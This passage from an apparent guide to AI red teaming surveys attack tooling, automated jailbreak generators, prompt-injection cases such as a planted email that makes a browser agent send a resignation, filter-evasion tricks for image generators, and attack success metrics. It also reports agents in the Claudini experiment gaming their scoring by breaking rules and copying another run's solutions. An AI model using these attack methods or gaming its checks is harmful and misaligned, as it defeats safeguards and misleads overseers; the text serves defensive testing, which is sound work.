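The target is whatever receives the prompt, which may be something other than a model. Testing the email assistant from the discussion of scoping would take two targets. The program first plants a message with a hidden instruction in the mailbox, then asks the assistant to summarise the new mail. If the testers have also put an invented secret in the mailbox, the judge can check whether that secret reached the outsider's address. Testers can rarely check for harmful text so exactly, so they often use another model as the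 judge, and that model also makes mistakes.

PyRIT stores every message and score, so a team can resume an interrupted run where it stopped, and can rescore old conversations if it later finds a better judge.

Each garak probe includes its own prompts and a list of detectors for the failure it is meant to cause, so a tester can start a scan with one command and no list of goals. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool runs all active probes by default and collects five replies to each prompt. The probes are tagged with categories from OWASP's list, CWE and the interview study by Inie, Stray and Derczynski, two of whom also worked on garak. A team that has linked its attack catalogue to those categories can see which of its entries the probes in a scan relate to.

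This makes garak convenient for a first look at a new model, and PyRIT better suited to goals drawn from a particular product's threat model. Anyone can read garak's stock prompts, including the developers of the model under test, so a clean result may mean only that the model has learned to recognise those prompts.

Neither tool plans an operation. By April 2026 PyRIT included more than 53 datasets and 70 converters, according to *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog. The post describes PyRIT as a toolkit and shows how to build the missing pipeline around it, including a rule for which results should block a release. The security company Dreadnode has gone further with an agent that takes objectives in plain language, then assembles the attacks, runs them and writes the report. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026)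 presents this as a way to let testers concentrate on probing. Testers would still need to check the stored record, because an agent can misunderstand an objective and produce a well-run test of something else.

### Budgeting a run

Suppose the catalogue supplies 40 goals and 12 techniques. The team wants to try each technique in three forms (its original wording, a translation and an encoding) and to make five attempts at every combination:

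40 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 7,200 conversations

If eight of the techniques need one message and four need ten, the target has to answer 28,800 messages. An attacking model writes 24,000 of them, and a judge that reads every reply makes another 28,800 calls. PyRIT handles four operations at a time by default, so at 15 seconds per exchange the run would take about 30 hours. If the judge flags 3% of the conversations and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking takes another 18 hours, and this reviewer time is often harder to find than the machine time.

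The team can reduce the total number of conversations by first running a few to decide which others to run. In this example, the team finds that the model answers four of the 40 goals without any jailbreak and cannot read the encoding.

| Step | Calculation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Send every goal as a plain request | 40 goals × 5 attempts | 200 |
| Try all techniques on a sample of the 36 goals that are left | 12 goals × 12 techniques × 2 forms × 2 attempts | 576 |
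| Test the four best techniques fully | 36 goals × 4 techniques × 2 forms × 5 attempts | 1,440 |
| Give the other eight techniques one try, untranslated, on the goals outside the sample | 24 goals × 8 techniques | 192 |
| Total | | 2,408 |

This is a third of the original number. The four goals that the model answers when asked plainly are already findings, and the other results give a baseline for judging the techniques. PyRIT includes such a baseline in most of its ready-made tests.

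Dropping the encoding attacks saves the most for the least risk, because the model can't decode the encoded prompts. In an old example on NVIDIA's page, a small GPT-3 model was vulnerable to only two kinds of encoding, while the newer ChatGPT was vulnerable to many more. The small model was probably worse at decoding rather than better defended.

Sampling is riskier. If a technique works on only two of the 36 goals, a random sample of 12 has a 44% chance of missing both. The last step in the table would try the technique once more on each goal, which is enough if it works reliably. But if it works one time in ten, a single attempt fails 90% of the time, and five attempts all fail 59% of the time. Choosing the sample by hand to include every type of harm helps catch techniques that work on only one subject. The plan can also miss combinations, because a technique that does badly in the sample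 never gets its five attempts in translation, where it might have worked.

Software can also prune the list of attacks during the run. Microsoft's *Scenarios*, in its June 2026 version, describes an adaptive test that usually picks the technique with the best record so far and occasionally picks one at random. It tries at most three techniques per goal by default, so our 40 goals would need no more than 120 pairings of goal and technique instead of 480. This is a good way to find some failure for each goal but a poor way to compare techniques, because a technique that fails early by chance gets few further tries. By default, most of the ready-made tests in the same documentation take at most four goals from each dataset, so a team that accepts the defaults should report the result as a quick check.

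Testers can also run multi-turn techniques with far fewer calls to the target. PyRIT has versions of Crescendo that replace a real ten-turn exchange with a simulated conversation placed in front of a single message. However, the attacker can't react to the target's replies along the way, and the interface must accept invented earlier turns, which an ordinary chat window does not.

Some attacks succeed only after far more attempts than any sensible limit would allow. In a competition run by Dreadnode, one automated session failed 613 times to get a chatbot to reveal a protected database table before a request with a slightly misspelled table name worked. Testers who stopped after five attempts per combination would have recorded that system as safe.

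### Models that propose and refine attacks

The methods described so far rely on techniques already in the catalogue. To find others, researchers began using one language model to attack another. In the simplest version, the attacking model receives a goal and writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model uses the answer and score to revise its prompt, repeating this until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. PAIR (2023) works this way. TAP (2023) writes several revisions at each step, discards the weak ones and continues from the rest. PyRIT now includes both as standard routines.

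Such a loop tends to stop at the first thing that works, and it may find much the same trick for every goal. Rainbow Teaming, published in 2024, was designed to produce variety. It stores prompts in a grid, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes each round:

1. The program takes a prompt from the grid and chooses a square for the new prompt, for example "fraud" and "role-play".
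2. A model rewrites the old prompt to fit that square.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. A judge compares the result with that of the prompt already in the square, and the more effective prompt stays.

This works because a prompt that succeeds for one type of harm often needs only small changes to succeed for another. Empty or weak squares also show where the search has found little. But the people who draw the grid decide what counts as variety. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) acknowledges that the categories are fixed in advance, that the method needs a lot of computing, and that it is unlikely to produce a prompt for one specific goal. The original design kept only one prompt per square. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that scores well enough, which preserves different tricks that share a square.

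Later systems store strategies instead of finished prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo, also from 2024, experiments on a target, records the strategies that raised its score, and combines them in later attacks. Building this library of strategies requires many exchanges between models, though *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) notes that users can load a finished library instead.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two agents. The first searches for recent papers on jailbreaks, scores them for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising attacks. It also proposes new combinations of attacks. If an attack succeeds on fewer than 30% of a small set of test requests, the agent revises it before adding it to the attack library. The second agent runs the tests. It records how often each combination of attacks has worked and what it cost, and uses this record to choose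 what to try next.

Zhou and colleagues compared the systems on HarmBench. The models are old by now, but the costs are still instructive.

| System | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model calls per test case (Llama) | Calls spent beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 4% | 26 | None |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 5% | 762 | None |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 16% | 0% | 4 | About 6,000 |
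| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 2% | 8 | About 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 28% | 14 | 82 |

AutoDAN-Turbo's library takes 60,000 calls to build, but each attack then needs so few calls that the total falls below TAP's after about 80 goals. The total would fall below PAIR's only after more than 3,000 goals. A library is therefore worth building for a team that tests often, but less so for a single small operation. Rainbow Teaming scores low partly because HarmBench sets specific goals, which the method was not designed for.

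Zhou and colleagues describe AutoRedTeamer as more successful than the other systems on every model, but their table shows AutoDAN-Turbo ahead on GPT-4o and tied on Mixtral. AutoRedTeamer's largest lead is on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant target, where the other systems hardly ever succeeded. A system that can choose among many attacks has more alternatives to try when the usual ones fail.

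### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The attacking models described so far learn only by reading notes and scores. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to repeat attacks that succeeded.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained this way against its browser agent. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and repeats this several times before committing to a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker learns faster from each failure than a criminal could.

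Many earlier automated attacks aimed only to get an agent to produce certain words or make a single wrong tool call. OpenAI's attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks with dozens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used the attacks to train a new version of the agent and to improve the safeguards around it.

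OpenAI also says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. This is good evidence that automation can add to what people find. However, the company gave no success rates and did not say what the human testers found that the attacker missed.

An attacker trained only to succeed can also become repetitive. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter open model to attack a smaller one, Phi-4-mini, which was learning to defend itself at the same time. For each goal the attacker wrote 16 attacks. A successful attack earned a reward r of 1 and a failed one earned 0, and the training signal A compared each reward with the group's average r̄ and standard deviation σ:

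A = (r − r̄) / σ

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a training signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the attacker learns nothing from them. A successful attack that repeats an earlier trick gets the same signal as one that uses a new idea, so the attacker isn't rewarded for searching further once it has something that works.

Tava measured variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the average distance between attacks on the same goal. After 24 updates, three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained model's variety. Over the same period, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. A team that tracked only the success rate would have missed the loss of variety.

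In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so an early check would have missed the decline. The distances measure how much the texts differ, which isn't quite the same as how many weaknesses they exploit. An attacker could exploit one weakness with many wordings, or drop many wordings that never worked. The models were also small. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

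In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the untrained model's successful attacks were also slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. Among the trained models, though, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks. Training seems to reduce variety somewhat, but stronger attackers don't necessarily produce less varied attacks.

If the attacks don't vary enough, developers may end up training their safeguards against thousands of versions of a single attack. Several research groups have therefore added a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. A red team can also group successful attacks by the weakness they exploit, fix or block the most common weakness, and run the attacker again.

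### Claudini: agents that devise attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did the work of researchers who invent attacks. The agents wrote programs that compute optimised strings from a model's weights, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves.

The researchers gave each agent a library of 33 earlier methods with their results, a script for scoring new ones, and a fixed amount of computing per attack. In most experiments the agent was Claude Opus 4.6. It read the existing methods, wrote a new one, tested it, looked at the result and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds. The researchers then tested the new methods on targets the agent had not seen.

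One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a classifier that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled a harmful request as safe, whether or not any model went on to give dangerous instructions. The best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of the requests, while two independent runs of the experiment produced methods that succeeded on 75% and 80%.

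In another experiment, the agents practised making three small models output meaningless sequences of tokens. The researchers then applied the resulting methods to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best new methods made it produce a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after the researchers had used standard software to tune its settings.

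The agents relied heavily on the library. When the researchers reduced it from 33 methods to one, the results got much worse, as measured by a loss that is lower when the attack comes closer to making the model produce the chosen text.

| Agent | Best loss with 33 methods | Best loss with one method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Without the library, even the better agent did worse than standard software, which achieved 1.70 by tuning the strongest old method. The agents could still find earlier work on the internet. Claude found another published method there and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the one it had.

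Most of the improvements came from combining parts of old methods and tuning them. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search gets stuck. Claude and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that did about as well, independently reached the same central idea, so running several different agents doesn't guarantee different attacks. The researchers consider their results a lower bound, partly because the agents had to run a whole attack to test any idea, whereas a person could check something smaller.

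The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random starting points and starting each attack from the previous best answer. This improved its practice scores but not its results on unseen targets. GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. It also looked at the solutions of a Claude run on the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the GPT-5.5 run and went back to an earlier point. Anyone who automates the search for attacks needs targets that the agent can't see and a person who reads what it did.

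These methods are most useful to a developer that can test its own model's weights. For other red teams, the result about the library matters more. A well-kept catalogue of attacks and their results, including failures, is a record for people and also material an agent can use to build its next attack.

### Comparing people with automation

The largest direct comparison of automated and manual attacks comes from Crucible, Dreadnode's competition platform, where players try to make protected AI systems give up a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

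The gap doesn't show that automation would help everyone by that much, because users chose whether to write a program, and those who could were probably more skilled and determined. The manual group also includes casual visitors who gave up quickly. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer across the whole platform. Mulla and colleagues had to infer which sessions were automated from timing, volume and content, and they think they mislabelled some manual ones. They also work for a company that sells automated red-teaming.

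Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions eight, so automation's clearest advantage is the number of attempts it can make. Successful manual sessions were usually faster, with a median time to a solution of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes with automation. Part of this difference arises because people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes. In one manual session, a player got the secret on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a riddle game. Mulla and colleagues recommend letting people find a promising idea and using software to explore its variations. Their data fit this advice but don't prove it. Users who mixed the two approaches solved 63.1% of their challenges, against 76.9% for those who only automated, though people may have mixed methods on the harder ones.

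Comparing the costs of human and software attacks by counting attempts is misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defences with both, notes that software may make orders of magnitude more attempts and still finish sooner. Human skill also varies widely in open competitions, so the average entrant's results are a poor guide to what an expert could do. A red team would learn more by giving people and software the same money or the same number of days and counting the separate weaknesses each finds.

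Software tests for known risks more thoroughly than people do. Zhou and colleagues report that AutoRedTeamer's test cases, spread across 314 risk categories, were as varied as those in a collection curated by people, but somebody had to write the categories first. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly note that benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined. In one operation they describe, Microsoft's testers wondered whether a persuasive model could run scams by itself. They jailbroke it and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could talk a victim through the fraud. A program working through a list of forbidden requests would not have built this setup. PyRIT now includes a test for scam material, so software can repeat part of the work on every new model.

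Automation can find new ways to reach a goal, as OpenAI's browser attacker did, but there is much less evidence that it can identify a harm nobody has named. Red teams can sensibly use software for known goals and their many variations, and experienced people for unfamiliar products, unexpected uses and results that a program can't explain.

False alarms are the least studied part of the comparison. Crucible avoids them because a player either has the secret or doesn't. Most operations have no such proof of success, and when a program makes 7,200 attempts, its judge can be wrong about any of them. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations and only 1% of attacks succeed, about two-thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms. A person who attacks by hand reads each answer anyway and will discard many false alarms immediately.

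*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes several measures that suit this problem. Experts check a sample of the reported failures to estimate the rate of false alarms, and the software repeats each attack to see whether it works again. Only separate, confirmed weaknesses count, so 500 rewordings of one jailbreak count as one. The system is also scored on how far these weaknesses differ from known attacks.

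## Testing image, video and audio models

Red teams test models that handle pictures, video or sound in two ways. They attack a model through an image or recording it receives, where the harmful result may be ordinary text, and they try to make a generator produce harmful pictures, video or speech. Many chatbots now both read and make pictures, so one product may need both tests.

### Attacks through an image or a recording

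Microsoft's testers examined a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when they overlaid the instructions on an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who reported the case, gave neither the model's name nor a success rate, so the case is a reason to test image inputs but can't be used to estimate how often such attacks work.

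They attribute the failure to insufficient safety training. This looks like mismatched generalisation, the weakness that codes and rare languages also exploit. The model could read words in a picture, but it had learned to refuse mainly when the words were typed. A filter that checks only typed text has the same gap. Extracting the words from each image and passing them to the text filter would close part of it. However, an attacker can still split a request between the picture and the prompt so that neither looks harmful alone, and only a safeguard that considers both together can catch this.

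Microsoft's testers used the overlay as a jailbreak, but an outsider could put the same kind of picture in a web page or an attachment. A red team testing the email assistant discussed under scoping could send it the same hidden instruction as text, as a picture of text and, if it handles voice messages, as speech. Different results would show which channel the developers had neglected.

Someone with a model's weights can also compute tiny changes to an image's pixels that push the model towards a chosen answer. These changes are the visual counterpart of optimised strings, and a person looking at the image may not notice them.

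### Where a generator's safeguards sit

Image, video and audio generators often produce output in a different medium from the request. A prompt filter has to predict a picture from a sentence, so developers add checks at later stages.

| Safeguard | What it does | How an attack gets past it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Checks the written request before generation | Describes a forbidden picture in harmless words | The filter judges the words, and the harm is in the picture |
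| The model's own training | Limits what the model draws, or turns a harmful request into a safe one | Combines subjects that are each allowed | Models can combine things they learned separately |
| Editing limits | Restrict which pictures or videos users can upload and what they can change | Pairs an ordinary photograph with an ordinary-sounding change | Separate checks miss a harm that only the pair creates |
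| Output filter | Checks the finished image, or a video's frames and soundtrack | Aims for harm that depends on facts outside the picture | The filter can't see whether the person shown agreed, or how someone will use the result |

Image editing deserves its own tests because it can start from a real person's photograph. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, accepts pictures as well as text. According to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, published by the US National Association of Attorneys General, users got it to make an estimated three million sexualised images in eleven days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that depicted children. Thirty-five attorneys general then called on xAI to add safeguards immediately.

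OpenAI has used two approaches to this problem. When it launched the video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it removed most of the opportunity by limiting what users could submit. They couldn't upload videos or ask for public figures by name, and they faced restrictions on uploading realistic pictures of people. The system was supposed to show real people only if they had opted in through a feature called "cameo". ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, allows editing, and one of its safeguards analyses the uploaded image and the instruction together to spot malicious changes. A red team should test this safeguard with images and instructions that are harmless separately, since the older checks may already stop other attacks.

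### How OpenAI tested Sora 2 and ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that outside testers from the company's red-teaming network tried to produce sexual content, extremism, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and help with wrongdoing. They also tested the rules about young people and the use of someone's likeness, tried to upload forbidden material, and tried to jailbreak the safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds.

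The company then turned thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming into an automated test. It ran the prompts through a version of the model that doesn't refuse and measured how many of the unsafe videos the output safeguards blocked and how many harmless ones they let through.

| Type of content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
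| Nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

The self-harm filter missed almost nothing, but it also blocked about one harmless video in nineteen, more than any other filter. A developer that published only the first column could improve its figures by blocking more videos of all kinds. These results cover only the output stage, so the prompt filter would have stopped some of the failures earlier. However, OpenAI did not say whether it kept the test prompts separate from those it used to adjust the filters.

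The safeguards checked a transcript of the soundtrack. A transcript leaves out the voice, so it can't show that a speaker sounds like a particular person or that a bland sentence is spoken in a threatening tone. So testers have to listen to some of the output themselves.

The campaign group Ekō ran its own test with accounts registered to teenagers, which were meant to have stricter limits. *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* reports that making videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm took only a few clicks. These results don't contradict OpenAI's figures, since a filter that misses one violent video in twenty will eventually let one through.

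OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a test with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI had an automated judge assess each picture ten times and used the consensus. It then measured separately which of the forbidden pictures each safety layer would have caught. The test covered the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it generates an image.

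| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all those generated | 0.9% | 0.8% |

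In thinking mode the model often turned a harmful request into a safe picture, so it made far fewer harmful ones. The filters caught a smaller share of the harmful pictures that remained, perhaps because the obvious cases had gone. The final failure rate was nearly the same in both modes, although thinking mode would have looked better in a test of the model alone and worse in a test of the filters alone.

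In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 60 bad pictures that the image layer had missed, so it was worth having. But the layers did not fail independently. Both missed 27 of the 685 bad pictures, and independent failures would have produced about 20 such misses. Some pictures are evidently hard for both layers, and a red team can learn more from studying those than from trying many more easy prompts.

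OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that unsafe images got through on 1.09% of adversarial prompts with one newer model and 1.41% with another, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. In April, Images 2.0 had failed only 0.9% of the time, probably because the test was different, so figures from separate system cards aren't safe to compare, even for the same product.

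Results for individual harms are even less certain. Neither new model let through any extremist pictures, but the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. A system that failed 7% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 39. The highest failure rates, 2.86% and 3.27%, were for pictures connected with crime and other wrongdoing.

OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 do not mention a general campaign by outside red-teamers. For Images 2.0, OpenAI brought in a bioweapons expert after testers had prompted the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert found a few that were accurate enough to possibly give more help than other available tools. OpenAI responded with a biological-risk policy for images, which it applies to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. It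 kept the policy for Images 2.5, although that model stayed below the company's threshold for high biological risk. A text filter would not catch the content of a diagram, so a team that has tested a chatbot's written answers on such subjects can't assume that those tests cover its pictures.

### Harmless words and unsafe pictures

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a public competition to collect prompts that look safe but lead to unsafe pictures. Entrants discovered, for example, that red liquids and foods such as wine, tomato juice, paint and jam could stand in for blood. A request for red paint contains nothing for a prompt filter to block. The organisers opened the contest to the public because private red teams are small and often rely on automated methods, which miss subtle harms. They released the annotated prompts and a tool for exploring them.

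The entrants were looking for failures, so the collection can't show how often an innocent user would meet one. It does supply test cases for both attackers and innocent users. For example, an attacker can use "paint" to get a gory picture past the filter, and a person who wants paint may get what looks like a murder scene. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the second case is probably worse, even when the pictures are identical.

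Images and videos are hard to score. If a prompt asks for paint, a judge who has read it may see paint in a picture that a stranger online would take for blood. Hiding the prompt from the judge gives a better idea of how the picture would affect that stranger, though the team will still need the prompt to work out what went wrong. Depictions of real people are hard to score for a similar reason. Whether a video of someone dancing is harmless or humiliating may depend on whether they agreed to it, which a judge cannot tell from the footage. Testers can prepare by using the faces of colleagues who have consented in writing and recording in advance which uses each has allowed.

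Culture causes further disagreement, because a gesture or religious figure that is unremarkable in one country can be a serious insult in another. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 language models safety training only in English, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Their refusals carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. This is an encouraging result for translation, but the refusals reflected the same idea of harm in all four languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues want people from different backgrounds to help redefine the harms.

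Some failures are visible only across many pictures. In another operation, Microsoft checked a text-to-image generator for gender bias by writing prompts about people, such as a secretary and a boss, without stating their gender. The team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A male boss and a female secretary in 45 of the 50 pictures would be a pattern, but a single such picture wouldn't prove bias, since such offices exist.

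Microsoft published four representative pictures from the test and no counts. Fifty pictures are enough to find a strong bias but not to measure it precisely. If 40 of the 50 bosses were men, the model's true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. The team also has to choose what to compare the result with. Its verdict will depend on whether it uses an even split, the actual share of men among bosses, or the share in the country where the product is on sale, so the choice belongs among the criteria a team writes down before testing.

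### When making the evidence is a crime

A red team normally proves that a model can produce harmful output by getting it to do so. When that output is child sexual abuse material, making or keeping it may be illegal, even if no real child was involved and the testers delete it at once.

American law makes it risky for companies to test whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on purely virtual images in 2002, and that the federal statute now used against such images also requires them to be obscene. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, accordingly concluded that the constitution protects only some AI-generated material as speech. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* takes the stricter view that red-teaming with such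 material is illegal even when it is simulated. The two views have much the same practical effect for a company, because it cannot know before running a test whether the output will be legal.

In September 2025, federal law gave no protection to people testing whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Arkansas had made an exception for adversarial testing, but a state can't shield anyone from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn proposed a narrow federal safe harbour. The Justice Department could also promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith computer-security research in 2022, though a later administration could withdraw the promise. The main objection is that offenders might pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's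 employees and contractors.

Congress does not appear to have acted on this by late 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* called for a good-faith safe harbour in state law, which would leave the federal problem unresolved.

Britain has gone further, but testers there do not yet have a legal defence they can rely on. Making or possessing AI-generated child abuse images is already a crime there. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. Ministers can attach conditions, make it an offence to break them, and withdraw an authorisation. The UK government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet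 Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The section protects a tester only if ministers have made the regulations and the tester has an authorisation, and ministers do not appear to have made the regulations by late 2026. The Act also makes it an offence, with up to five years in prison, to make or possess a model adapted to produce abuse images, but that part was not yet in force in August. The government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise ordinary developers.

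### Indirect tests

Teams without permission to test directly look for evidence they can gather lawfully. Thorn, a charity that builds child-protection technology, suggests testing separately whether a model can draw a child and whether it can draw a nude adult. If it can do both, Thorn reasons, teams should assume it can combine them. This is a cautious rule for deciding which models need safeguards, but it doesn't test whether those safeguards work.

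Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary experiments her team automatically removed about 94% of the training pictures of a subject such as children. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses. A developer that has cleaned its training data therefore can't assume that the model is unable to draw what was removed.

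*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), by the industry alliance Tech Coalition, recommends testing with lawful stand-ins and related scenarios, chosen with help from child-safety specialists and lawyers. For example, Sora 2 has classifiers that apply stricter limits when an uploaded picture seems to show a minor. A team can use ordinary family photographs, with permission, to test whether these classifiers recognise teenagers as reliably as small children. Each such test covers only one component, so it can miss gaps between components.

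WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, announced that researchers had found a way to audit models for harmful capabilities without generating any output. This would be especially useful for the open models that offenders adapt, which have no company filter.

Classifiers that detect abuse images need real examples for testing, and few organisations are allowed to hold any. Thorn's engineers send their models to authorised partners and wait for feedback, which slows corrections. Until recently, outsiders knew little about how well these classifiers worked. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own classifier, with sections on its performance across demographic groups and on trials with partners. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*,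 called this rare in a field where platforms depend on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers.

Even a careful indirect test can produce illegal material by accident, so the team should decide beforehand who stops the run, who may look at the output, and how to report it. In the United States, reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose system was receiving over 30 million a year in 2024. The Tech Coalition has written a standard template that marks a report as the result of testing, with no ordinary suspect or victim, so investigators don't spend time looking for one.

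## Scoring attacks and comparing results

After a run, a red team usually summarises its verdicts on all the attempts as an attack success rate. This percentage depends on what the team counts, how often it tried and how many mistakes the judge made. The usual formulas treat each attempt as either a success or a failure, while the weighted rate in the Four-Checkpoint Framework gives partial credit.

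### Success per attempt and per goal

The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The success rate per goal is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once. Suppose a team pursues 100 goals, making 50 attempts at each, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per goal could range from 2%, if two goals account for all the successes, to 100%, if each goal has one.

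If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Two studies of the same system could therefore correctly report 2% and 64%, one measuring success per attempt and the other success within 50 attempts.

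| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 | In 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

A success rate per goal means little without the number of attempts. It is a suitable measure when an attacker needs one particular answer and can keep trying. The rate per attempt is more relevant if the developer blocks accounts after a few suspicious prompts.

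Real attempts are seldom independent. As the Crescendo results suggested, some goals are much easier than others. If a tenth of the goals succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 2% per attempt, but 50 attempts at each goal will achieve only about 10% of them. Repeating a prompt also adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer. But an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed over successive attempts.

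Results also vary between attackers. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 participants in its public Arena made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a participant who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Many of the others probably gave up early, but differences in skill are likely to be part of the explanation.

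### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss a real success or report one that didn't happen. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it recognises. The observed rate combines the two:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

A team that knows the judge's error rates can solve this for the true rate:

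true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it labels 10% of attempts as successes. The true success rate is then 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. In 1,000 attempts there would be about 59 real successes, and the judge would correctly flag 53 of them. It would also wrongly flag 47 of the 941 failures, so nearly half of the flagged attempts would be false positives.

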